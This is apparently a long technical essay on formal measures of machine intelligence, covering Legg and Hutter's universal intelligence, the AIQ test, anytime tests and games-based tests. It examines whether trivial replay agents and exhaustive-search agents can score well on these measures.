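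One of their examples shows how strongly a limit standard favours search. One lever always gives a reward slightly below 1, say 0.99. Of 1,000 other levers, one gives 1 and the rest give nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a Bayesian agent that considers each of the 1,000 equally likely to be the good one always pulls the 0.99 lever. Thompson sampling tries about 500 of the others on average before it finds the one that gives 1, in effect enumerating them in random order. Only Thompson sampling meets the limit standard, because the Bayesian agent's reward stays 0.01 below the best forever.

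Regret is the total reward an agent loses, including early losses, compared with following the best policy from the start. If there are traps, regret can grow in proportion to time, because one mistake may reduce the reward in every later cycle. Leike and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the environment is recoverable. Suppose one agent has always followed the best policy, and another followed the worst policy before switching to the best. The difference between their expected future values must shrink to zero as the switch gets later. Under this assumption, and with suitable discounting, the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per cycle shrinks to zero.

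The lock with the alarm is not recoverable. With a fixed γ, the ordinary lock isn't recoverable either, because a wrong key press spoils the current episode, which matters just as much however old the agent is. If the agent looks further ahead as it gets older, one spoiled episode matters less and less, so the ordinary lock meets the condition.

The limit standards give an agent no reason to avoid traps, and an agent that meets them has to investigate traps in case they contain a large reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that a strongly optimal agent that cannot secure near-maximal rewards forever will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or lose every opportunity to do so. They propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and aims only to do at least as well as the mentor in the limit.

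### Enumeration as a working program

The objection was about a few lines of code, and such code can succeed if the environment resets. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber's *Optimal Direct Policy Search* describes a program that enumerates policies without modelling its environment. It tests a batch of policies, giving each a limited computing time and averaging its reward over several episodes. It then uses the best one for a much longer run of episodes. In each new round, the batch, the time limit and the number of tests grow, while the share of episodes spent on testing shrinks towards zero.

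They prove that the agent's average reward converges to the best that any program could achieve. The environment may involve chance and may hide most of its state from the agent, but it must have finitely many states and its episodes must end. This class of environments is wider than Dobrev's deterministic games, and the policies the agent finds can be closed-loop.

Glasmachers and Schmidhuber tested the method on a grid of 48 positions with an exit on the right. The agent saw only a 0 or a 1 at each position, and its actions had the opposite effect 30 per cent of the time. To keep the search practical, they replaced general programs with lookup tables that chose an action from the last few observations. The best policy used the last three observations and was number 128 on the list, so the search first reached it in round 13. By their formulas, again with natural logarithms, that round had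 about 4,600 test episodes and 430,000 episodes with the table that had done best. Performance was stable from about round 20. They don't claim that the method is practical for real problems.

So the objection holds for this class, because an agent that enumerates policies reaches the same limit as any cleverer program, and a standard based only on the limit rates them equally. The objection fails for the class of all deterministic computable environments, where enumeration succeeds only in a form that no computer can run. But no other program becomes optimal in the limit there either, however intelligent it is.

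Lattimore and Hutter doubt that this matters much in practice, because the environment that defeats a program is roughly as complex as the program, and the world is not generally designed to defeat a particular agent. They note that a computer with a source of random numbers could run their agent on any class of computable environments that a program can list. One such class consists of deterministic environments with finitely many states and rational rewards. But in that class, the agent that goes down the list is weakly optimal, so the objection applies again.

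Recent work has added new kinds of agents without setting a time limit on learning. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents AIQI, an agent that predicts its own future reward directly, without a model of its environment. AIQI comes within any chosen margin of strong optimality, but it never stops exploring at random. With γ = 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, the paper's theorem allows it to explore in at most one cycle in 1,000. The theorem also assumes that the agent's collection of possible predictors includes a correct one for its own future rewards. Kim and Lee show how to satisfy this assumption with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it.

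*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) contrasts convergence in the limit with a stricter guarantee, PAC (probably approximately correct), for environments with resets. A PAC method must find a nearly optimal policy with high confidence within a finite number of steps. By this standard, the length of an enumerating agent's search would count against it. Leike and colleagues think guarantees with a definite rate of learning are probably impossible for very large classes of environments.

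## Legg and Hutter's measure over all computable environments

Unlike the limit standards, Υ counts every reward from the first cycle. It also covers many environments that don't suit a program that tries everything. There are good reasons to expect an enumerating agent to do badly on an ordinary reference machine. However, any computable policy can score close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to favour it.

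### Chance, capped reward and missing resets

The class of environments includes random ones, where a single win is weak evidence that a strategy is good. Suppose an agent plays the Two Coins Game with fair coins, tries the guesses 0, 1 and 2 in turn, and keeps the first one that wins. It settles on 1, the best guess, only 52 per cent of the time. After settling, it guesses correctly in 38 per cent of rounds on average, compared with 50 per cent for an agent that always guesses 1. An enumerating agent can avoid this mistake by testing each guess many times, but this takes longer.

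Time matters because of the cap on total reward, which Legg and Hutter chose over a fixed discount factor, γ. With γ = 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, and any fixed horizon is too short for some tasks. Five moves are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They also wanted a single definition of intelligence, not a different one for each value of γ. With the cap, each environment determines when rewards arrive.

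The cap prevents an agent from making up for early failures by winning forever. Suppose a win on the ten-digit lock in episode j earns 1/(j(j + 1)), so an agent that always wins collects 1 in total. An agent that first wins in episode J and wins every episode after that collects 1/J. The sequence enumerator's average score over all 1,024 codes is about 0.007.

No agent can do better on average without a clue to the code. If the code is on a screen, an agent that reads it scores 1. The program enumerator that finds the copying rule on its 50th attempt scores 0.02, whereas it scored 0.95 with equal rewards in all 1,024 episodes. If the reward for winning instead halves with each episode, its score falls below a trillionth.

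Critics objected that the real world has no such cap. Legg and Hutter replied that reward is an interpretation of the world's state, and that a separate goal system could make this interpretation and apply the cap.

The definition of an environment also doesn't guarantee a reset, and one of Legg and Hutter's examples allows no second attempt. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. The player keeps the note after a yes and loses it after a no. In the 13th round, the questioner shoots the player if they say yes.

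An enumerating agent that starts with twenty yeses dies in that round, so it never tries the next sequence on its list. A replay agent that has stored the right answers collects $190. An intelligent player who has learned that yes earns money also dies, while a dim player who says no survives, which Legg and Hutter attribute to "dumb luck". They accept such failures in individual environments as long as the test rewards sensible choices on average.

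An enumerating agent therefore does well only in environments with resets, recognisable wins and rewards that don't run out during the search. These environments' share of the total weight depends on the reference machine, and nobody can calculate it exactly.

### How Legg and Hutter rank simple agents

Legg and Hutter compare several simple agents by reasoning about which regularities each can exploit. They place both a random agent and the chess machine Deep Blue near the bottom, although the random agent does well in environments that give high rewards whatever it does.

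Legg and Hutter's simplest learner keeps a table of the average reward that followed each pair of observation and action. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best average for its current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. Legg and Hutter rank it above the random agent and Deep Blue, because nearly every environment has some structure the learner can use. But it can't learn to alternate between up and down, because its table leaves out its previous action. A second learner can learn this pattern because its table covers the last two cycles.

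Both learners consider only the next reward. In another of Legg and Hutter's environments, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. After climbing, it slides down and receives 16 times what resting would earn in that cycle. Both rewards halve every cycle. Alternately climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much in total as always resting, but the two learners mostly rest. A third learner, which adds up its estimates of the next two rewards, climbs. Legg and Hutter rank it highest of the three.

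Legg and Hutter did not include an enumerating agent, but their environments show how one would perform. Suppose it tries pairs of actions and keeps the first pair that brings any reward. If "up, up" is first on its list and "up, down" is second, it soon alternates between up and down and collects a quarter of the available reward. On the slide, "rest, rest" brings a reward immediately, so the agent rests forever and gets less than a fifth of the maximum reward. It could compare all four pairs before choosing, but this takes eight cycles, and by then only 1/256 of the reward is left. Dobrev's enumerating agent avoided this difficulty because each of his games ended in a clear victory, loss or draw.

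These comparisons don't settle where the enumerating agent ranks, because it does better than the simplest learner in some environments and worse in others. Legg and Hutter say that such comparisons become hard to establish in theory as agents become more complex, and they don't know how well a human would score.

### The Garden of Eden

In *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, Alexander and Pedersen give the clearest case against trying everything. They allow rewards from −1 to 1 and describe a "Garden of Eden" in which one action is forbidden. The agent receives a reward of 1 before it does anything and −1 the first time it takes the forbidden action. Every other reward is 0, so its total is 1 if it never takes the forbidden action and 0 if it does.

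An enumerating agent receives no further reward after the first, so it never finds a sequence to settle on. It keeps working through its list until it takes the forbidden action, and ends with 0. The simplest replay agent, which repeats one allowed action forever, ends with 1.

Suppose there are ten actions, each equally likely to be the forbidden one. An agent that knows the rules can take any action and, if no penalty follows, repeat it forever. Its expected score is 0.9, while the enumerating agent still scores 0. Here, unlike on the plain lock, the best possible agent does much better than blind search.

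The environment penalises other kinds of trial and error too. Legg and Hutter's three learners all act at random a tenth of the time, so each will eventually take the forbidden action with probability 1. In Legg and Hutter's framework, where rewards can't be negative, a garden could stop giving rewards after the forbidden action, so an agent would keep what it had earned but receive nothing more.

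### Lookup tables and single environments

The philosopher Ned Block challenged conversation tests of intelligence by imagining a machine that passes one by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter concede that their measure is open to the same challenge, as is any test based only on behaviour. They reply that an agent with a very high Υ can solve a huge range of problems, and that for their purposes it doesn't matter if it does so with an absurdly large table.

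Such a table exists in principle. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove, for a discounted version of Υ, that a computable policy can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. The policy stores AIXI's actions for every possible history of the first k cycles and acts arbitrarily afterwards. If k is large enough, the later rewards contribute very little to the score. The argument also works with Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward, because their rewards are never negative and the rewards from the first k cycles approach the full total as k grows.

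With γ = 0.99, the table must cover 459 cycles to guarantee a score within 0.01 of AIXI's. The table is closed-loop, with a separate entry for each sequence of outcomes the agent might observe, so even with only two possible outcomes per cycle it needs about 10^138 entries. For comparison, Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, cites an estimate that the universe contains at most 10^90 bits of information. Somebody would also have to fill in the table with AIXI's actions, and AIXI is uncomputable.

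*Intelligence via ultrafilters* proves that no single deterministic environment can serve as a measure of intelligence by itself. For any deterministic agent, however clever, there is a second agent that ignores its observations, repeats a stored list of the first agent's actions, and earns exactly the same total reward.

Υ avoids this problem only if its score depends on many environments. An agent that replays a stored code to open one lock will fail on a lock with a different code. Although the sum in Υ has infinitely many terms, a badly chosen reference machine can give one of them nearly all the weight.

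### A machine that favours one environment

Hibbard shows how to build such a machine. The one-bit program "1" produces a computable environment of our choice, which therefore has complexity 1 and weight 1/2. Every ordinary program needs n + 1 extra zeros at the start, and programs that start in any other way run forever without producing an environment. With n = 10, ordinary programs are 11 bits longer, and all the other environments together weigh less than 0.001. An agent's Υ is then half its value in the chosen environment, plus less than 0.001.

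If the chosen environment is a ten-digit lock with a particular code, a replay agent that stores the code scores at least 0.5, and no agent can score as much as 0.501. If the lock gives a single reward of 1 at the first win, however late, an enumerating agent that tries every combination with a few lines of code also comes within 0.001 of the maximum, so the objection holds on this machine.

The standard defence of Kolmogorov complexity is that changing the reference machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter expect this number to be small for reasonable machines. It is small in Hibbard's example, but 11 extra bits still divide an environment's weight by 2,048. Leike and Hutter explain that the change matters less for prediction, because a program predicting a computable sequence makes only a limited number of extra errors and can recover from them. They know of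 no similar guarantee for an agent that acts, and one error may be enough to lead such an agent into a trap.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that Υ's dependence on the choice of machine could even be useful. Someone who wanted to measure chess ability could choose a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. Υ would then be a family of measures, one for each machine, and a high score would mean little unless the machine was specified.

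### Equal weights and no free lunch

Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight, so to keep any one from dominating, Hibbard considers finite-state machines, environments with a fixed number of possible states, and gives equal weight to all machines with the same number of states. His machines are deterministic, meaning that the current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. He admits only machines that never return to an earlier state. This rules out resets, so neither trivial agent can rely on a winning sequence working twice.

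Hibbard proves that every agent then has the same score, the average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, every agent scores 0.5. The proof pairs machines that are identical except for the reward that follows one particular action in one particular state. The agent can be in that state only once, so until then it has the same experience with both machines and cannot have learned which reward will follow. Across all the machines, each reward is equally common at every step.

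This result is a "no free lunch" theorem, like the one by which all search orders are equally good on the lock. Removing resets therefore isn't enough to separate intelligent agents from trivial ones. Hibbard argues that the physical universe never repeats a state either, because some irreversible process is always under way. People can still learn because new situations resemble old ones. A useful measure therefore has to give more weight to environments in which the past helps predict the future, which brings back the problem of choosing the weights.

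### Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior

Hibbard's construction favours an environment, and Leike and Hutter show that one can also favour any computable policy. Their argument starts from the universal mixture, the weighted average of all computable environments, which AIXI uses to predict the results of its actions. In their version of Υ, an agent's score is its expected discounted reward in this mixture.

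Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior from any computable policy, such as always pressing 0. They define an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure from it. The dogmatic prior is a new mixture with weight 1/2 on this environment and ε/2 on the ordinary mixture, where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the new mixture is as universal as the old one.

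An AIXI agent with this prior can't find out that the threat is empty while it obeys, because both parts of the mixture predict exactly the same observations and its experience never changes the odds between them. With ε = 0.01, it always believes that disobeying has a 99 per cent chance of ending all its future reward. Its expected reward from disobeying is therefore less than 0.01, so it obeys whenever it expects more than 0.01 from following the policy.

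This AIXI can do very badly by ordinary standards. Suppose it is rewarded for each bit it predicts correctly, and the favoured policy gets only every third bit right. It will follow that policy and do worse than an agent that guesses at random. If it maximises only the next reward, it predicts well, because possible later losses don't affect its choices. Leike and Hutter prove that for some dogmatic priors AIXI's score on the ordinary Υ is arbitrarily close to the minimum.

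Ordinary AIXI can also score badly, because its top score depends on sharing a reference machine with the measure. A measure built on a different machine can give nearly all the weight to one environment, in which AIXI's first action leads to hell (minimum reward forever) and every other first action leads to heaven (maximum reward forever). AIXI then scores close to 0, while an agent that starts with any other action scores close to 1.

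The most important consequence for the objection from replay and search is Leike and Hutter's proof that, for any computable policy and any margin, there is a universal mixture under which the policy scores within that margin of the maximum. Their example is a policy that does nothing, but the theorem also applies to replay agents and to any enumerating agent that a computer can run. The favoured policy may still earn little reward, in which case the maximum is also low because the prior penalises all the alternatives.

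For an agent with a finite lifetime, a different prior gives all policies exactly the same score. Suppose there are two actions and the agent lives for m cycles. Every program on the new machine must begin with m extra bits, one for each cycle, which determine whether the machine swaps the two actions in that cycle. All combinations of swaps have the same weight, so the agent's choices don't affect its average score.

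### Pareto optimality

AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This holds whichever reference machine determines the weights. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

The proof uses "buddy environments" for each policy. Suppose another policy does better than yours in some environment. The two policies must then choose different actions after some shared history in that environment. A buddy environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever after your policy's action and 0 forever after any other. Your policy does better there, so the other policy can't be at least as good in every environment.

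A policy that always presses 0 is therefore Pareto optimal, and so is one that tries every code on a lock. Both can still score lower than AIXI on Υ, because a buddy environment may have very little weight on a fixed reference machine. Ranking agents over this class therefore requires deciding which environments matter more, and in Υ this depends on the reference machine.

### Restricting the machine

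Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine. They expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and found that the ranking of their simple examples was not very sensitive to it. Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural machines by how easily they simulate one another. Leike and Hutter report that this failed because the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

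They also consider a restriction based on compilers, which are programs that let one machine run another's programs. One could fix a reference machine and accept only machines with short compilers to and from it. If the agent's lifetime is long, this rules out the machine that makes all policies equal, because ordinary programs need an extra bit for every cycle.

Limiting compiler length works less well against a dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, ordinary programs need only 7 extra bits on the dogmatic machine. The compiler in the other direction must contain a description of the favoured policy, but this is very short for a policy such as "always press 0". The limit would therefore exclude machines that favour complicated policies before those that favour trivial ones. Leike and Hutter also point out that someone must still choose the original reference machine.

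They are more hopeful about repairing the agent by adding exploration, but that doesn't repair Υ, whose scores still depend on the machine.

### Symmetric machines

Alexander and Hutter propose requiring the machine to be symmetric, a restriction that does deal with replay agents. Like Alexander and Pedersen, they allow rewards from −1 to 1. Each environment has a mirror image in which rewards have the opposite sign, and a machine is symmetric if every environment has the same complexity as its mirror image on that machine. Almost any machine can be made symmetric by starting each program with a keyword that determines whether to reverse the rewards.

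On a symmetric machine, every agent that ignores rewards scores exactly 0. It takes the same actions in an environment and its mirror image, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. A replay agent that has memorised the code to a lock scores 0 even if that lock and its mirror image carry nearly all the weight. If a win in episode j is worth 1/(j(j + 1)), the agent gains 1 on the lock and loses 1 on its mirror image. An agent that knows the code but responds to rewards can stop using it after the first penalty in the mirror image, so it loses only 1/2 there.

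An enumerating agent also responds to rewards, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. On the mirror lock the right code brings a penalty, so the agent never settles on it and enters it only once in every 1,024 episodes. Averaged over all codes, the agent gains about 0.007 on the lock and loses about 0.001 on the mirror lock. Its combined score is small but positive. The symmetry requirement also doesn't prevent a machine from giving more weight to environments that suit the agent better.

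The requirement also allows Hibbard's problem in another form. Alexander and Hutter themselves describe a symmetric machine on which one environment and its mirror image dominate the score. Alexander and Pedersen go further and describe a machine that is symmetric except for the Garden of Eden, which has a weight of 1/2 while its mirror image has 1/4. For agents that ignore rewards, all the other environments cancel out, and the score is a quarter of their value in the garden. An agent that blindly repeats an allowed action scores 1/4.

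Alexander and Pedersen use this machine to raise a different problem. One agent has a 1 per cent chance of taking the forbidden action each turn, and another has a 99 per cent chance. The first has a 37 per cent chance of keeping its reward for 100 turns, and the second has almost none. Over an infinite life, both are certain to lose it, so both score 0. Alexander and Pedersen propose measuring intelligence with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities and can separate the two agents. They acknowledge that discounting would also separate the agents, but think that Legg and Hutter had good reasons to avoid it.

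### Votes and ordinary programs

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* compares two deterministic agents using votes instead of weights. Each deterministic environment in an infinite list counts as one vote for whichever agent earns more reward there, however small the margin. An ultrafilter determines which sets of environments count as a majority. With a "free" ultrafilter, no finite set is a majority, so memorising the solutions to a million environments can't decide the result.

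Memorising several solutions doesn't help either. Suppose an agent stores two sequences and uses its observations to choose between them when they first differ. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* proves that this agent ranks equal to an agent that replays only one of the two. The same argument extends to any finite number of sequences. On Υ, by contrast, each useful sequence added can raise the agent's score.

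The choice of ultrafilter causes a similar problem to the choice of reference machine. For any infinite set of environments, there is a free ultrafilter that makes it a majority. So if a trivial agent does better than a clever one in infinitely many of the listed environments, some free ultrafilter ranks the trivial agent higher. Variations on Leike and Hutter's buddy environments provide infinitely many such cases if the list includes them. The method also can't be used as a practical test, because nobody can write down a free ultrafilter explicitly.

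Hibbard's own, more concrete remedy is to write the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, which he expects to make them more like the physical world. Numbers allow an agent to recognise that a new situation is close to an old one. He would also set a minimum program length, so that a few very short programs can't dominate the score, and a maximum, so that the number of environments is finite. He offers no proof that replay or enumerating agents would score badly on such a measure.

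## Tests that sample or reweight environments

Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because it sums over infinitely many environments and no program can calculate their K. Legg and Hutter suggested approximating it by generating environment programs at random, letting the agent play in each one, and weighting its scores by the length of the programs. The scores of replay and enumerating agents on such a test depend largely on the designer's choices about how long the agent plays, whether it gets second attempts and which environments to leave out.

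### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the suggestion into a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generate each program by choosing bits at random until the program is complete, so a given program of l bits comes up with probability 2^(−l). Because short programs appear more often, a plain average of the agent's scores gives simple environments more weight without the need to calculate K.

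The programs are written in BF, a language whose eight instructions move a pointer along a tape, change the symbol there, read input, write output and loop. In every cycle, the test places the agent's recent actions on an input tape and runs the program. The first symbol the program writes is the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the next is the observation. Legg and Veness discard programs that take more than 1,000 steps in any cycle, and programs that lack either a read or a write instruction.

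They added a ninth instruction, which writes a random symbol, so that not every environment would be deterministic. The sample still includes some deterministic environments. If all nine instructions were equally common, about 31 per cent of ten-instruction programs and about 9 per cent of 20-instruction programs would lack the random instruction and be deterministic.

One extra bit determines whether the test reverses the sign of all rewards, and Legg and Veness run each program with both settings. Gains and losses therefore cancel on average for any agent that ignores rewards, as they do on Alexander and Hutter's symmetric machines. A replay agent ignores rewards, so its expected AIQ is 0 whatever sequence it has stored, the same as a random agent's.

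The enumerating agent is better off because each run is one long trial of up to 100,000 cycles, and all cycles count equally. An agent that spends 1,000 cycles searching uses only 1 per cent of a 100,000-cycle trial. Legg and Veness decided against discounting because it would give the least weight to the later cycles, when the agent has learned the most.

The search has to be short, though. With five possible actions there are 15,625 sequences of six actions, and trying each once takes 93,750 cycles. Trying every sequence of two or three actions takes only a few hundred cycles, so an enumerating agent could do well wherever repeating a short pattern is enough. But the test doesn't guarantee a reset, and the agent would have to recognise a good pattern from its average reward.

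Legg and Veness tested a similar agent, Freq, but not this one. Freq in effect searches through action sequences of length one. It ignores its observations, records the average reward for each action, and takes the action with the best average, except in a fixed share of cycles, when it picks one at random.

They compared Freq with a random agent, three versions of Q-learning and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. They tuned the settings of each learning agent and used 10,000 sampled programs per test, except for MC-AIXI, which needs much more computing time. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the order from lowest to highest was:

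1. Random, with a score of 0
2. Freq
3. Q(0), the simplest form of Q-learning
4. Q(λ), which also gives earlier actions credit for a later reward
5. HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate
6. MC-AIXI

Crude search thus beat random play but lost to every agent that used its observations. In shorter trials, all the learning agents scored lower. Their ranking stayed the same except for MC-AIXI, whose more complex model of the environment takes longer to learn. Changing the number of symbols to 2, 10 or 20 did not qualitatively change the results.

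In a sample of 200,000 valid programs, almost 40 per cent had ten symbols or fewer, and Legg and Veness found that those with fewer than five did not produce very interesting environments. To save computing time, their software concentrates on the groups of programs that contribute most to the uncertainty in an agent's score. When it evaluated HLQ(λ), this reduced the share of programs with ten symbols or fewer to 20 per cent. The software corrects for this when it calculates the average, so short programs keep their full weight in the final score.

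Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiment. His results matched the originals for Freq and the three versions of Q-learning but not for MC-AIXI, and the number of actions did have some effect. The differences between agents were small, which he took as a sign that the setting may be too simple. Small differences would be expected if many of the sampled programs reward all the agents about equally. In another 2018 paper with the same main title, he turned to semantic analysis of the programs to improve the environments.

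*An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) concludes that AIQ, despite its limitations, is the most suitable candidate for a practical test. Researchers still use it. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) applies it to two widely used deep reinforcement learning methods.

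AIQ's limit of 1,000 steps per cycle rules out strong chess programs as opponents, because they need far more steps than that to choose a move. A general agent should nevertheless be able to play against them.

### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, argue that sampling by simplicity alone repeatedly produces the same few trivial environments. They estimate that the 16 or so environments with a complexity of four bits or less would have about 95 per cent of the weight. Many simple environments also give the same reward whatever the agent does, so they can't distinguish between agents.

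"Measuring Universal Intelligence: Towards an Anytime Intelligence Test" proposes a test that an examiner can stop at any moment and that becomes more accurate the longer it runs. The test adapts to the agent's level and uses only environments that meet certain conditions.

The environment must be reward-sensitive, which means that whatever the agent has done so far, its later actions can still affect its reward. More precisely, an environment is n-actions reward-sensitive if, after any sequence of actions, there are two continuations of equal length, at most n actions long, that lead to different total rewards. The ten-digit lock satisfies this with n = 19, because an agent that has just entered a wrong first digit needs nine presses to finish the episode and ten more to open the lock in the next one.

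This condition excludes environments in which a replay agent or a random agent ties with an intelligent one because nothing they do affects the reward. But it also excludes the lock with the alarm and the Garden of Eden, the two environments where the enumerating agent most clearly failed, because both can reach a point after which no action affects the reward. The test therefore leaves out the worst failures of blind search and can't show whether an agent avoids a mistake that would end all future reward.

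Less severe traps remain, since an agent may go through the wrong door and never get back, as long as its actions still make some difference on the other side. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe considered requiring that every situation be reachable from every other, but rejected this because agents in many real environments get no second chance. They expected agents that always get one to become greedier and less reflective.

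Some familiar games fail even the weaker condition. In draughts, a player can reach a position in which every move loses. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest changing the scoring so that losing in 45 moves is better than losing in 25.

The environment must also be balanced, which means that rewards range from −1 to 1 and an agent acting at random has an expected total of 0. This prevents random agents from scoring well in environments where reward is easy to get, and very fast ones from accumulating reward just by acting often. It doesn't prevent the enumerating agent from scoring well. If the ten-digit lock is balanced by giving a reward of −1/1,023 for every wrong code, that agent still averages about 0.50 over 1,024 episodes.

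A replay agent can also do well in a balanced environment. In one of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's examples, a white ball and a black ball are in two of three cells, and a robot chooses a cell by pressing one of three buttons. It earns 1 for the white ball's cell, −1 for the black ball's cell and 0 for the empty one. The balls appear at random in one of four arrangements, two of which have the white ball in the first cell. A robot that always presses the first button averages 1/2, while one that always presses the second or the third averages −1/4. A random agent averages 0, the mean of these three scores. The first robot therefore beats the random agent without looking at anything, although a robot that looks for the white ball earns 1 every time.

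AIQ's reversal of rewards reduces every replay agent's expected score to 0. In a balanced environment, a stored sequence chosen at random also scores 0 on average, but a lucky or well-informed choice can still succeed.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe measure complexity with a version of Kt, the quantity that sets the order of programs in Levin search. They define the running time as the longest time the environment's program takes to respond to an action. Unlike K, this version of Kt is computable if one limits the number of interactions, and it makes slow environments rare. It counts only the environment's computing time, so it has no direct effect on either trivial agent. Like AIQ's time limit, it gives little weight to environments that contain a powerful opponent.

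To prevent rote learning, the test never presents the same environment twice, so a replay agent can't reuse a solution it stored on an earlier visit. The rule still allows repetition within an environment, so an enumerating agent can search for the code to a lock that resets itself.

The agent's own time does count. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe warn that otherwise an inefficient exhaustive search might be good enough for intelligence. Their test starts with the simplest environments and a short time limit, for example one microsecond. The limit grows by half after every environment, so from one microsecond it exceeds ten minutes after 50 increases. The environments become more complex when the agent's average reward is positive and simpler when it is negative.

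A second version limits actions instead of time, with an allowance that starts at one action and again grows by half with each environment. The enumerating agent needs an average of 5,125 key presses to open a ten-digit lock. The allowance first exceeds this in the 21st environment, at 5,394. If the agent succeeded there and next faced a 12-digit lock, it would need almost five times as many presses, but its allowance would have grown by only half. An agent that could read the code from a screen would need 12 presses.

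Under a time limit, a fast agent could exploit the test by acting at random until its average reward happened to be positive and then stopping. To prevent this, the timed version counts fewer of an agent's actions the longer it stays idle. If an agent makes 20 moves in the first quarter of its time and then stops, only the first five count.

### Humans against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified form of the test to Q-learning and to 20 people from a university department (PhD students, researchers and teachers). This form had no adaptive levels and ignored speed.

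Each environment had between three and nine connected cells. Two objects, Good and Evil, moved between the cells, leaving positive and negative rewards respectively. Both repeated the same fixed pattern of moves regardless of what the player did. Players could see all the cells but had to work out which object was which. Each test had seven exercises, ranging from 20 steps with three cells to 80 steps with nine, for a total of 350 steps.

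Q-learning took the same 20 tests and had two advantages. The researchers had chosen its settings by trying 400 combinations on random environments, and they thought most of their simplifications favoured it. But people could carry experience over from one exercise to the next.

The average reward was 0.259 for Q-learning and 0.237 for the humans, with standard deviations of 0.122 and 0.150. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated each environment's complexity by compressing the pattern of moves. Q-learning and the humans both scored lower when the pattern was more complex, with correlations of −0.444 and −0.257.

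A sample of 20 people could easily miss a modest difference between people and Q-learning, but Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent and had expected a good test to show a large difference. They concluded that the test was probably not general enough. They suspected that the cause was the distribution of environments, which made very simple patterns likely and rich interaction almost impossible. Legg and Veness similarly suggested that the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people.

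Q-learning achieved the tie by learning from its rewards as it went along, not by blind search. A stored path that followed Good would have earned a high score, but each exercise allowed only one attempt. Even with just three choices per step, the shortest exercise had about 3.5 billion possible paths. So a test can fail to separate a simple learning program from a person even when the enumerating agent has almost no chance of doing well on it.

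The researchers wanted environments with more scope for accumulated knowledge, social abilities and reactions to the player. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) addressed the social part by placing agents of different abilities together in cooperative and competitive tasks. Replaying a memorised strategy is less reliable in these tasks, because another agent that learns may respond differently to the same moves the next time.

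Other tests based on program length leave out interaction. Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced one, the C-test, in 1998. The test-taker must give the next symbol in a series, so an enumerating agent has no environment in which to try out sequences of actions. Legg and Veness object that the test leaves out exploration, which they consider an important part of intelligence. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues applied a more recent test, also centred on prediction, to frontier AI models.

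### Games and the speed prior

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, propose sampling games instead of arbitrary programs. They first consider replacing Legg and Hutter's weights with the speed prior (Schmidhuber, 2002), which gives high probability to environments that a computer can calculate quickly, rather than to those with short descriptions. For their own test they choose a simpler formula that adds the logarithm of a game's expected running time to the length of its description.

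Counting running time towards an environment's complexity reduces the weight of some hostile environments. One example, from Lattimore and Hutter, runs a copy of the agent and rewards the agent only when its action differs from the copy's. If the agent needs a million steps to choose an action, running the copy adds about 20 bits to the environment's complexity and divides its weight by about a million. This gives little protection to a simple enumerating agent, because it chooses its actions quickly and a copy of it therefore takes little time to run.

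The complexity penalty also applies to opponents that a general agent should be able to face. Schaul and colleagues treat a fixed opponent as part of the game and include its program length and computing time in the game's complexity, so a game against a stronger opponent usually has less weight.

Every game must end and have a bounded score, and the agent has a fixed total amount of time. It starts in a learning phase, where rewards don't count. It decides when to switch permanently to an evaluation phase, and the game resets when it does. Its final score is its average reward over the games it completes in the evaluation phase.

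This arrangement suits the enumerating agent well. Suppose the budget allows 2,000 episodes on the ten-digit lock. The agent finds the code within 1,024 episodes, switches, and scores 1. An agent that reads the code from a screen also scores 1, because the score doesn't depend on how many episodes each agent needed. With a 20-digit lock and no screen, the budget would run out after the enumerating agent had tried only about 0.2 per cent of the codes.

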